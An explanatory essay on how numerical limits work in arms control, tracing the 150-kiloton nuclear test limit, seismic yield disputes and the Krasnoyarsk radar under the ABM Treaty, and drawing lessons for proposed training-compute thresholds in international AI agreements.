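# Numerical limits in arms control and compute thresholds for AI agreements

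## What a numerical limit in an agreement is meant to do

An arms control agreement is a promise between states to restrict the weapons they build, test, keep or use. Many of these agreements set numerical limits. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their nuclear weapon tests at or below 150 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT), and in 1987 they gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. People who want international agreements on artificial intelligence have proposed a similar limit on the computation used to train a model. A number used this way is a threshold, above which a party may not act at all, must declare what it is doing, or takes on further duties.

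### From the limit to the response

An arms control agreement depends on four steps. The parties write a limit that separates what they may do from what they may not. They monitor each other by collecting evidence about what the other side is doing. They verify compliance by using that evidence to judge whether the other side is keeping the agreement. If they judge that it is not, they respond. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) divides the process into five steps, adding a separate analysis stage in which specialists sort and compare the raw data before anyone decides what it means.

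Writers often blur the line between monitoring and verification. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, uses "verification" for both gathering information and judging it. Ifft's *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* defines verification more narrowly, as a judgement at the political level, but then uses the two terms interchangeably. The narrower sense is more useful because gathering information and judging it fail in different ways. A satellite can miss a factory, but even a government with excellent photographs of the factory can misread them or decide not to make an accusation.

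Some of the evidence comes from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, seismometers and other sensors, used without the other side's help. Woolf points out that states would run most of these with or without a treaty, whereas on-site inspections happen only because a treaty provides for them. Declarations are another source of evidence, and they help even when they are false. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that an outsider would need to know most of a country's missile bases to disprove a false national total, but a single visit can expose a false figure for one base.

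Evidence also has to arrive in time for others to respond. Breakout is a move from permitted activity to the forbidden result before they can do so, and the time it would take determines how quickly evidence must arrive. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays civilian, typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. The agency chose those intervals to detect a diversion of material before anyone could finish a bomb. Critics whom Baker cites think faster enrichment equipment has made the intervals too long.

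The American and Soviet treaties had no neutral body to rule on violations. Each side judged the other's compliance and took its complaints to a standing commission of the two parties. Most complaints were technical and ended with an explanation or a change of procedure, according to *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019). If talks failed, a party could leave the treaty. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council, but governments then decide how to respond. None of these measures deters a party that does not mind getting caught. How much verification is enough remains a political choice.

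### Why negotiators like numbers, and how numbers fail

A numerical limit gives both sides the same test. Each can use its own radars to check whether a missile flew further than 500 kilometres. If the test were whether the missile was meant for defence, they would argue about intentions, and neither side could win. Podvig and Woolf find that many early disputes between Washington and Moscow grew out of vague treaty language. When Paul Nitze, an adviser to the Reagan administration, vouched for the 1987 missile treaty before the Senate, he relied on the clarity of its text as well as on its inspections.

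A complete ban is a simpler rule than a threshold. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) conclude from the historical record that complete bans have held up better in wartime than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. A threshold always permits something. They think the intricate American and Soviet limits made up for this because only two parties had to agree and because the rules governed what states built in peacetime rather than what they did in battle. A limit on training compute would also apply to what is built in peacetime, but the number of parties that had to agree would depend on who could train a large model.

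Numerical limits can fail in at least five ways. The most obvious is that outsiders cannot measure the limited quantity. Radar can measure a missile's range, but an autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remotely controlled one because the difference is in the software.

Sometimes the parties can measure the quantity, but only with a large error. According to *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, nuclear tests near 150 kilotons are easy to detect and to identify as explosions. The dispute was over how to estimate their size.

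A third weakness is an unclear counting rule. A counting rule is the agreed rule about what counts towards a limit and how. A companion treaty to the 1974 limit covered peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those for digging canals. Van der Vink and Paine explain that it capped each explosion at 150 kilotons but allowed a group of simultaneous explosions to total 1,500. Without that rule, one party could have called a group of explosions totalling 1,500 kilotons lawful while the other called it a tenfold breach.

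The number may also be a poor proxy. A proxy is a measurable quantity that the parties limit in place of the danger they care about. Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile, whatever they carried, because missiles were easier to check for than nuclear warheads. That worked reasonably well, since a warhead is much less of a threat without a missile. A proxy is of little use if an opponent can evade it. Before the First World War, states outlawed poison gas released from projectiles. Lamberth and Scharre write that Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, technically complied with this rule because the gas was released from canisters.

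Finally, a party can hide the activity altogether. In the years before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors checked Iraq's declared nuclear sites while a secret weapons programme went on in adjacent buildings. Even accurate measurements at the declared sites could miss it.

### False alarms, missed violations and readings near the limit

Because of measurement error, a government may accuse a party that kept the limit (a false alarm) or fail to recognise another party's breach (a missed violation). With a given instrument, it can make one of these mistakes rarer only by making the other more common.

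Suppose an agreement sets a limit of 100 units, and the instrument used to check it gives readings that are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 20. A party at exactly 100, which the agreement allows, will produce a reading above 100 half the time. If the other side waits for a reading above 140 before it complains, it will wrongly accuse that party only about 2 percent of the time, but a party that cheats by operating at 120 will escape notice 84 percent of the time. A reading of 110 fits a true value of 95 exactly as well as one of 125, so a single reading near the limit is weak evidence of whether a party has complied.

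Repeated measurements make cheating easier to detect. Over ten events, the cheat at 120 has about an 82 percent chance of producing at least one reading above 140, compared with about 21 percent for the party at 100. But these figures assume that the errors are independent, and repetition does not correct an instrument that always errs in the same direction. Estimates of Soviet nuclear test yields had roughly this problem. Analysts did not properly allow for differences in geology between the American and Soviet test sites, and Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argue that the resulting overestimates led to incorrect claims of Soviet cheating. Opponents of the treaty argued that uncertainty in the measurements made the limit impossible to verify. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, relays their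 complaint that a 150-kiloton test could sometimes register as 300.

Negotiators can write an allowance for error into an agreement. The 1974 treaty and its companion tolerated one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, under what became known as the "whoops" clause. The clause addressed the tester's difficulty in predicting the exact size of an explosion, not the observer's difficulty in measuring it.

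Another remedy is to use a cheap check that produces many false alarms to pick out suspicious sites, then examine those sites with a slower, more reliable one. Baker compares this to pooled testing for a disease. The system doesn't have to catch every violation. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material from a declared site, and UNIDIR argues that even an imperfect system deters cheating, because a cheat can never be sure of going unnoticed.

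### Clauses on location and capability

Some treaty terms avoid the measurement problem by restricting something other than an amount. A location clause allows an object or activity only in certain places, or facing a certain way. Suppose two neighbours agree to keep heavy artillery west of a particular river. A satellite photograph of a gun on the east bank is enough to show a breach, and nobody has to establish the gun's range or why it was moved. However, the clause also prohibits harmless guns east of the river and allows dangerous ones west of it.

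A capability clause restricts systems according to what they can do or what they are for. Suppose the same neighbours ban any drone that can select and attack a person without an operator's command. The ban directly covers what they fear, and changing a drone's size or speed doesn't exempt it. But it also revives the argument about intentions and hidden features that a number was supposed to prevent. One encouraging precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which sets no limit on a laser's power but prohibits the use of weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Lamberth and Scharre judged in 2023 that it had worked so far, though they also hold that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable.

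### Training compute

A current AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers. To train it, the developer passes examples through the model, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the gap. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks. The calculations consist of additions and multiplications. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model, while FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and analysts often express other chips' capacity in "H100-equivalents".

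The developer can estimate the total before starting, because it is nearly fixed by decisions made in advance about the size of the model, the amount of data, and how many chips to reserve and for how long. For example, 10,000 H100s running for 30 days at 40 percent of their peak rate would perform about 10^25 operations. More exact formulas exist, and they matter once a law has to define what counts. An advance estimate is useful because a regulator could in principle refuse permission before the model exists, whereas a seismologist learns the size of an explosion only afterwards. The developer holds the estimate, though, so a foreign government would have to get it from a declaration or infer it from chips and electricity.

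More compute has tended to produce more capable models because it allows a larger model and more data. As both have grown, models have made fewer errors in predicting text and have become better at a wide range of tasks. Developers responded by using more compute, and Lamberth and Scharre report that the amount behind frontier models grew ten billionfold between 2010 and 2022. But the relationship between compute and capability is only a tendency, and it changes over time, whereas a 150-kiloton explosion is as destructive today as it was in 1974. The compute needed for a given level of performance on one standard image-recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If the same rate held for a dangerous capability, a developer could reach it after three years with one-sixteenth of the original compute.

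An agreement also has to specify which computation counts toward the limit. Pre-training is the first and traditionally the largest stage, post-training refines the model, and inference is running the finished model. Lamberth and Scharre recommended control at the training stage because inference needed so much less compute and because a trained model that has leaked is very hard to contain. Developers have since found that long post-training, and letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, can add a good deal of capability. A count that stops at the end of pre-training therefore leaves out more of the computation that contributes to a model's capability than it did in 2023.

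### How often states have accepted inspection

Most arms control agreements do not provide for independent verification. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) uses a database at Uppsala University to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by the oversight each provides. The categories, from strongest to weakest, are independent verification, self-reporting without checks, consultation, and no oversight. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements have no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026.

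Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, used the same database to study inspections and counted 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other in 95 percent of cases, while in treaties among many states, an international body carries out the inspections in 47 percent of cases. All ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means, such as satellites, appear in two-party treaties, so the database contains no precedent for an AI agreement among many states that protects satellite observation.

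Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the intensity of verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100 and found that it was only loosely connected to how dangerous the weapons were. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than the rest, but the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19, while START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear arms, scored 59. The researchers chose the weights behind these scores, and all three Uppsala analyses came out of a two-day research sprint, so the broad pattern deserves more trust than the exact scores.

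Where states accepted thorough checks, the record is good. Baker compared three kinds of nuclear agreement (against the spread of weapons, on the size of the American and Russian arsenals, and on testing) and found no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each kind. The failures came in earlier, weaker systems, especially at sites that states had not declared. He argues from this that verifying rules on large training runs could be made about as manageable as problems that nuclear inspectors have already handled. Engineers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing what the chips are working on, and governments would have to set up an incomplete system early, with powers they could extend quickly.

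The argument is reasonable but rests on few cases. Hardly any states are known to have tried to cheat the strongest systems, but this may be because few wanted to cheat rather than because the systems deterred them. Baker also notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and give off radiation. Chips are mass-produced commercial products and emit nothing as distinctive.

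Five questions make it possible to compare limits as different as an explosion's yield and a model's training compute:

1. What is measured, and how close is it to the danger that worries the parties?
2. Who measures it, and does that depend on the other side's cooperation?
3. How large is the error, compared with the margin that would matter?
4. What is left out, whether through the counting rule, the choice of proxy or concealment?
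5. What follows a breach, and can it follow soon enough to be of use?

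## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They did not ban underground tests, partly because they could not agree on how many on-site inspections a complete ban would need. On 3 July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), each government announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit, but the treaty did not enter into force until 11 December 1990. For most of that time, Americans argued about whether the Soviet Union was violating the limit.

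### Where the number came from

The two leaders had hoped for an agreement on long-range missiles. When that proved out of reach, they still needed something to sign, so they turned to a test limit. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), a first-hand recollection from the Soviet side, describes a text drafted in about three weeks and printed on special treaty paper with the limit left blank. The Soviet weapons and defence ministries wanted to be able to conduct large explosions. As the writer roughly remembers it, they asked for an allowance of one or two tests above 1,000 kilotons, three or four of 500, and so on down.

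According to *The Politics of Verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, and Nixon arrived in Moscow proposing 100. Before the Soviet side could answer, Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150, because the Secretary of Defense had insisted overnight on at least that much. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 was chosen because it disrupted the American weapons programme least. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage, because large tests in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union could test at a remote Arctic site on the island of Novaya Zemlya.

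The parties also delayed the limit until the spring of 1976 to finish the companion treaty on peaceful explosions, and both used the time to test large warheads. Some of the American tests were two to seven times the coming limit. The director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory later testified that these tests had given the United States the data it needed for its next generation of warheads, and that it assumed the Soviet Union had done the same. The delay made the treaty easier to accept but less important. A Soviet test at 200 kilotons in 1980 would have broken the rule but might have taught the designers little they had not learned in 1975.

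The "whoops" clause, an understanding that excused one or two slight breaches a year, went to the Senate with the treaty in July 1976. It let both sides test closer to the limit than a strict rule would have, although it did not quantify "slight". If actual yields varied around the intended yield with a standard deviation of 10 percent, a test aimed at 150 kilotons would exceed the limit half the time. One aimed at 130 would exceed it about 6 percent of the time, so a country that conducted ten such tests a year would breach the limit about three times in five years. To cut the chance to one in a thousand per test, designers would have to aim at about 115 kilotons.

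### From a seismic wave to a yield

An underground explosion sends out several kinds of seismic wave. The fastest are P waves, which compress and stretch the rock as they pass through the body of the Earth. They are also the easiest to record from thousands of kilometres away, so American analysts relied on them in the 1970s. The method, which the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) sets out in detail for Congress, begins with a magnitude for the signal at each station:

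m = log(A/T) + B

Here A is the largest swing of the ground in the first few seconds, in nanometres; T is the duration of one cycle of the wave, in seconds; and B corrects for the distance from the explosion. The logarithm is to base 10, so one extra unit of magnitude means a wave ten times as large. Magnitudes differ between stations, typically by 0.3 to 0.4 units, because local rock can focus or amplify the wave. Correcting for each station's known bias reduces the scatter to between 0.1 and 0.15, and averaging over many stations reduces it further.

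Next, the analyst converts the average magnitude into a yield, Y, in kilotons. The general relation is

m = a + b log Y + bias correction

where a and b come from explosions of known yield, and the bias correction allows for differences between test sites. (An outsider who infers a model's training compute from chips and electricity also depends on a conversion, with errors of its own.) The constants that the US government used were secret. Evernden and Marsh worked out a version for large explosions in Nevada from yields that the government had declassified:

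log Y = 1.25m − 4.95, which is the same as m = 3.96 + 0.80 log Y

A 150-kiloton explosion in Nevada therefore has a magnitude of about 5.70, and a 300-kiloton explosion about 5.94. Because doubling the yield raises the magnitude by only about a quarter of a unit, an error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third.

Both countries defined a kiloton as a trillion calories of explosive energy but counted only the energy released promptly, and the Office of Technology Assessment found no generally accepted definition of "prompt". The two sides could therefore have measured their own tests slightly differently, but the dispute that followed was over a much larger discrepancy.

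### Why Soviet tests looked larger

The Earth's upper mantle beneath Nevada is unusually hot, and hot rock absorbs P waves. The main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold, stable rock that lets them through. An explosion there therefore produces a larger signal at a distant station than an identical one in Nevada. Seismologists call this difference the magnitude bias.

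If the gap is 0.35 units, a 150-kiloton test that would have registered 5.70 in Nevada registers 6.05 at Semipalatinsk. The Nevada formula converts 6.05 to about 410 kilotons. If the slope b is 0.75 instead of 0.80, the same gap multiplies the yield by 10^(0.35/0.75), or 2.9, and the estimate rises to about 440 kilotons. With either slope, a test exactly at the limit appears to have nearly three times the permitted yield.

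American officials had an early warning of this. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion called LONGSHOT on the Alaskan island of Amchitka, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. With the slope given above, that error corresponds to a difference of about 0.46 units.

Nobody could measure the gap at Semipalatinsk directly without an explosion of known size there, so seismologists estimated it in several ways. The most useful check came from Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and largely bypass the hot zone. Evernden and Marsh compared the two kinds of wave for 33 Soviet tests. The yields they calculated from P waves with the Nevada formula were three to four times as large as those from Rayleigh waves, and the geology suggested that the P-wave estimates were wrong. P waves also travel more slowly through hot rock, and their arrival times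 implied a gap of 0.45 at Semipalatinsk. A third method, based on how the rock filters out high frequencies, gave 0.35. Evernden and Marsh settled on about 0.45 for Semipalatinsk and 0.35 for Novaya Zemlya. The Office of Technology Assessment put the gap for the Soviet sites at 0.3 to 0.4.

### The charge of cheating

The US Air Force centre that ran the monitoring network began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons as soon as the limit took effect in 1976. The Carter administration complained privately, and Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that the Soviet magnitudes needed a bias correction. But according to van der Vink and Paine, the reviewers recommended only about half the correction the data supported, to make sure they never underestimated a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh give the official magnitude correction as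 0.2.

Meanwhile the largest explosions at Semipalatinsk grew. Their P-wave magnitude was about 5.8 just after the limit took effect and later reached 6.2. Evernden and Marsh's formula turns those magnitudes into very different yields, depending on the correction:

| Bias correction | Yield at magnitude 5.8 | Yield at magnitude 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 kt | 630 kt |
| 0.20 (official value from 1977) | 110 kt | 355 kt |
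| 0.35 | 75 kt | 230 kt |
| 0.45 | 55 kt | 175 kt |

In 1984 the Heritage Foundation accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. It described the 1977 correction as a political device that had cut the estimates in half so that the Carter administration would not have to confront Moscow. It counted 15 tests since 1978 that appeared to be substantially over the limit, some as large as 350 to 400 kilotons. The formula gives the same range for the largest tests with the official correction of 0.2.

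Heritage's better argument compared Soviet tests with each other, so it did not depend on the correction. Tests at one site share the same geology, so analysts can compare their sizes even without a reliable way to convert them into kilotons. Heritage estimated that the tests after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those before. If the earlier tests had been at the limit, the later ones were at about 300 kilotons. If the later ones were at the limit, the Soviet Union had spent almost three years testing at less than half of what the treaty allowed, which Heritage found hard to believe.

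The comparison is sound, and the table shows the same jump in every row, but the argument relies on the weak assumption that a country will always test up to its limit. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that tests at Semipalatinsk had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and that the Soviet Union may have moved its large tests there from Novaya Zemlya. Heritage also calculated that the measurements would have to be wrong by a factor of nearly four for the Soviet Union to have complied, and counted this against the treaty. Yet an uncorrected gap of 0.45 units produces an error of a factor of 3.7.

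Through the 1980s the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Its critics also estimated that some tests exceeded 150 kilotons. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh found that the five largest tests averaged about 175 kilotons, with a statistical error of only 5 to 10, so chance alone can't explain the excess. They suspected a remaining error in the conversion, which is plausible, since raising the correction to 0.50 would bring the average down to 150. They also saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 rather than 150. If those yields were real, the Soviet Union might have invoked the understanding on slight breaches, though five such tests would be hard to pass off as accidents.

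The Office of Technology Assessment printed a second calculation, by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and others. For the six largest tests at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986, P waves alone gave yields from 140 to 176 kilotons, with an average of 153. Adding Rayleigh waves for the two tests that had usable ones lowered the average to 150. Sykes had chosen his correction of 0.35 to make the two kinds of wave match, so their agreement is not evidence that the yields are right. His correction was smaller than Evernden and Marsh's, yet his yields were lower, so the two teams must also have used different magnitudes or formulas.

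Evidence from outside seismology also supported the larger correction. American intelligence estimated that several new Soviet missiles of the mid-1970s carried warheads of 300 to 600 kilotons. With a correction of 0.2, the Soviet Union appeared to have tested almost nothing in that range before 1976, but to have conducted five tests at 600 to 800 kilotons, a size for which it had no known warhead. With a correction of 0.35, the estimates for those five tests fell to 400 to 500 kilotons. This argument doesn't depend on the geology of Kazakhstan, but it does assume that the Soviet Union tested its warheads at full yield.

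The critics were a small circle. Van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, Sykes sat on its advisory panel, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that was helping to monitor the Soviet site. The most telling assessment therefore came from Livermore, a laboratory that designed nuclear weapons. Its internal documents reported no evidence of Soviet cheating, and its director repeated this to Congress in 1985.

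### What a factor of two means

Officials described American yield estimates as accurate to within "a factor of two". For a test with a true yield of 150 kilotons, 95 percent of estimates would therefore fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The range extends further above 150 than below it because yield is estimated from seismic magnitude, which is logarithmic, so equal errors up or down in magnitude multiply or divide the yield by the same factor.

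Pentagon witnesses told Congress in 1987 that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been 300, and concluded that the Soviet Union could test at such levels at least occasionally. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test has only a one in 40 chance of being estimated at 150 kilotons or less, and the same chance of being estimated at 600 or more. A government planning to cheat could not control whether its test was underestimated or overestimated.

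The protection this gives depends on the accuracy of the readings and how far the test exceeds the limit. Suppose the observer complains only about readings above the 95 percent band for a legal test. If the error is a factor of two, complaints start at 300 kilotons, and the natural logarithm of the reading has a standard deviation of ln 2 / 1.96, or 0.354. A 200-kiloton test has to be overestimated by half to reach 300 kilotons. Since ln 1.5 is 0.405, that is 1.15 standard deviations, which happens about 13 percent of the time. If the error shrinks to a factor of 1.3, complaints start at 195 kilotons, and the same test produces a reading above that level about 58 percent of the time.

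| True yield | Factor of 2 (complain above 300 kt) | Factor of 1.5 (above 225 kt) | Factor of 1.3 (above 195 kt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kt (legal) | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 200 kt | 13% | 28% | 58% |
| 250 kt | 30% | 69% | 97% |
| 300 kt | 50% | 92% | over 99% |

In the 1970s the Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted the factor of two. They reasoned that a single unnoticed test over the limit would be worth little to the Soviet Union, and that a programme of such tests would be noticed. Seismology could also achieve the accuracy in the last column. Averaging independent methods reduces random error, so three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of two give a combined factor of about 1.5. At the Nevada site, researchers at the Pentagon's research agency combined P waves with two measures based on other waves and reduced the factor to 1.33. The Office of Technology Assessment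 thought the same approach would immediately give 1.5 to 1.6 at the Soviet site, and 1.3 after calibration with a recorded explosion of known yield there.

These percentages assume the bias correction is right. Suppose the true gap is 0.45 and the analyst subtracts only 0.2. The estimated yield of a legal 150-kiloton test will then average about 308 kilotons. With a random error of a factor of two, the estimate crosses the 300-kiloton line 53 percent of the time. With a factor of 1.3, it crosses the 195-kiloton line practically every time, so reducing the random error without fixing the bias would have made a false accusation almost certain.

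### A cable beside the bomb

The 1974 protocol did provide for calibration. Each side was to give the other the yields of two past tests from every geologically distinct part of its test sites, but only after ratification. Senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted the yield estimates, and without ratification the United States did not receive the Soviet data that would have improved them. Heritage objected that the Soviet Union could supply false yields. The objection had merit, since the protocol gave neither side a way to check the other's figures.

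The Reagan administration's answer was to measure the explosion at the test site, with a technique called CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments). Before the test, a crew drills a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lowers an electrical cable into it. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface track the length of the surviving cable over a few thousandths of a second. A stronger explosion drives the shock wave outward faster, so analysts can calculate the yield from the wave's speed and the properties of the rock.

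The administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. Van der Vink and Paine point out that CORRTEX, like seismology, infers energy from the movement of rock, although the administration called the measurement direct. At around 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on the time window from which readings are taken, and the analyst had to know from earlier tests which window to trust. For a 62-kiloton American test in granite, readings from a 4.5-millisecond window averaged 110 kilotons, while a 3.7-millisecond window gave 60.

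A calibrated seismic network could match CORRTEX's claimed accuracy without putting foreign crews at every test. It could also monitor for secret tests, which CORRTEX could not do because it required a second hole drilled near the explosion beforehand. This difference mattered to both supporters and opponents of a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that opponents of further limits saw CORRTEX's shortcomings as virtues because working on it took time away from pursuing a complete ban. CORRTEX was still useful because it could measure a Soviet explosion without relying on a Soviet figure or a guess about the mantle, and one or two such measurements were enough to calibrate the seismic stations.

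Heritage reported in 1984 that Moscow rejected on-site measurement, but by 1988 the Soviet government had agreed to the Joint Verification Experiments, in which each country's specialists tried out their methods on a nuclear test at the other's site. At the Nevada test, according to press reports, CORRTEX gave readings of 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. American officials said that the true yield was clearly below 150, and the Soviet press agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had put it at 140, as planned. A reading of 163 is well within a factor of 1.3 of 140, so CORRTEX was as accurate as claimed. In saying that the test was under the limit, however, American officials were asking for the allowance for error that the United States had been slow to give Soviet tests.

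### The 1990 protocol

Negotiators finished a new protocol containing both methods in June 1990, and the Senate unanimously consented to the treaty in September. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) summarises the terms. Each side could take seismic and CORRTEX-type measurements of the other's tests if the planned yield was above 50 kilotons, and could send inspectors to the site if it was above 35 kilotons. The parties also exchanged data on the boundaries and geology of their testing areas.

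These lower thresholds apply to the yield that the tester says it has planned. A government could try to escape measurement by announcing a 30-kiloton test and firing a 200-kiloton one, but seismic stations would detect the discrepancy because it is far larger than the error of any of the methods. Rough seismic measurements from a distance were therefore used to check the declaration, which triggered precise measurement of tests near the limit.

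By then the US government had softened its accusation. In February 1990 the Bush administration's report to Congress dropped the word "likely" and stated only that past evidence had "suggested" some tests over the limit. The year before, a Soviet journal had published the yields of many old explosions. A seismic array in Norway had recorded a third kind of wave from four of them, and all four readings agreed with the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. Four explosions are a small sample, and the agreement could have been just as close if the published yields were all too low by the same proportion. The US government held better evidence, including the yield of the Soviet joint experiment and five others that Moscow had supplied, but declined to release it.

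Because calibration could correct the estimates of old tests as well as new ones, the Office of Technology Assessment argued that a government that had been cheating at Semipalatinsk would never have offered it. The offer is weaker evidence about the tests of the late 1970s, which took place under different leaders. Better measurement ruled out the idea that the Soviet Union had routinely tested at twice the limit. It could not show whether a particular test in 1982 had been 145 kilotons or 165, because even measurements from a cable in the ground, with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, could not have distinguished those two yields.

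It also left the political disagreement unresolved. Carter had set the treaty aside because he wanted a complete ban and feared that a fight over ratification would hinder it. Reagan and Bush wanted to continue testing, and the Bush administration told the Senate that it would consider no further limits until the new procedures had been in use for some time. The new measuring rights came too late for any Soviet test, because the last one took place on Novaya Zemlya on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force.

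## The Krasnoyarsk radar: limits on place, direction and purpose

During the dispute over Soviet test yields, the United States and the Soviet Union also argued about a radar station near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. Both sides knew the station's position and direction, whereas outsiders could only estimate the yields. The United States said that the station broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited systems for shooting down strategic missiles, the long-range missiles that each country aimed at the other's homeland.

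The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains the reasoning behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. If one side built a good national missile defence, the other would build more offensive missiles to be sure of getting through, and neither would agree to limit those missiles. The treaty therefore banned any missile defence of the whole national territory. It allowed each side to protect two areas, with at most 100 interceptor missiles and 100 launchers in each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area.

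A limit on interceptors alone would have been hard to check because, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* pointed out, nobody could count the small interceptors the other side had built and stored without visiting its factories and depots. Large radars, by contrast, take years to build and stand in the open. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* (1985), the physicist Michael Lewis called such a radar the one part of a missile defence that a country has to start many years ahead, since it can add interceptors later. A country that already had the radars could break out of the treaty quickly, so Article I banned a "base" for a national defence as well as the defence itself. In its letter submitting the treaty to President Nixon, the Department of State (1972) explained that a "base" could include radars deployed for other purposes.

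### The clauses on radars

Article VI(b) allowed each country to deploy new radars for early warning of a missile attack only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar at the edge of a country, facing out, can track warheads as they approach but loses them once they pass overhead on the way to targets inland. It can warn a government of an attack, but it is badly placed to guide interceptors that protect the interior.

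Under Article VI(a), a capability clause, neither side could give non-ABM missiles, launchers or radars the ability to counter strategic missiles, or test them "in an ABM mode". The Department of State gave the example of an anti-aircraft missile modified to hit a strategic warhead. The treaty did not define "strategic missile" or "in an ABM mode".

The number is in a separate document, *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). Under Agreed Statement F, neither side could deploy a phased-array radar with a "potential" above three million, apart from some exceptions. A phased-array radar steers its beam electronically instead of turning its antenna, which makes it especially useful for missile defence. The potential is

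potential = average emitted power (watts) × antenna area (square metres)

A radar that emits an average of 10,000 watts through an antenna of 300 square metres is exactly at the limit. The product of power and antenna area is a sensible proxy because it largely determines how far a radar can search. But for a given target and area of sky, the range grows only with the fourth root of this product, so a radar at half the limit can still search about 84 percent as far as one at the limit.

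Negotiators took the figure from the smaller of two radars that the United States was building near Grand Forks, North Dakota. The Department of State assured Nixon that the limit would not affect any other radar the country was planning. Like the 150-kiloton limit, the figure was based more on existing programmes than on any point at which a radar became dangerous.

The treaty banned phased-array radars above the limit, with some exceptions. A radar above the limit was allowed if it served the permitted missile defence, stood at an agreed test range, or gave early warning from the edge of the country. The parties could also deploy one anywhere to track objects in space or to serve as national technical means of verification. The treaty provided for no inspections, so each side depended on its own sensors to check the other, and a ban on all large radars would have removed some of those sensors.

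### What the satellites found

The Soviet government approved the station in September 1979, according to Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*. It was to be one of a series of large Daryal-type early-warning radars. An American satellite first detected it in July 1983, after several years of construction. American reconnaissance satellites could make out objects ten centimetres across, but cloud and the long northern nights had delayed the discovery.

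The station was about 800 kilometres from the border with Mongolia and faced northeast, away from it. Based on Podvig's coordinates and his estimate of its bearing, the centre line of its view crossed more than 3,000 kilometres of Siberia before it reached the sea. The treaty doesn't say how far inland the "periphery" extends, so a station 50 kilometres from the coast might have caused a dispute. But no plausible error in reading the photographs could have made Krasnoyarsk's location and direction comply, whereas the uncertainty in the yield estimates was about as large as the alleged violation.

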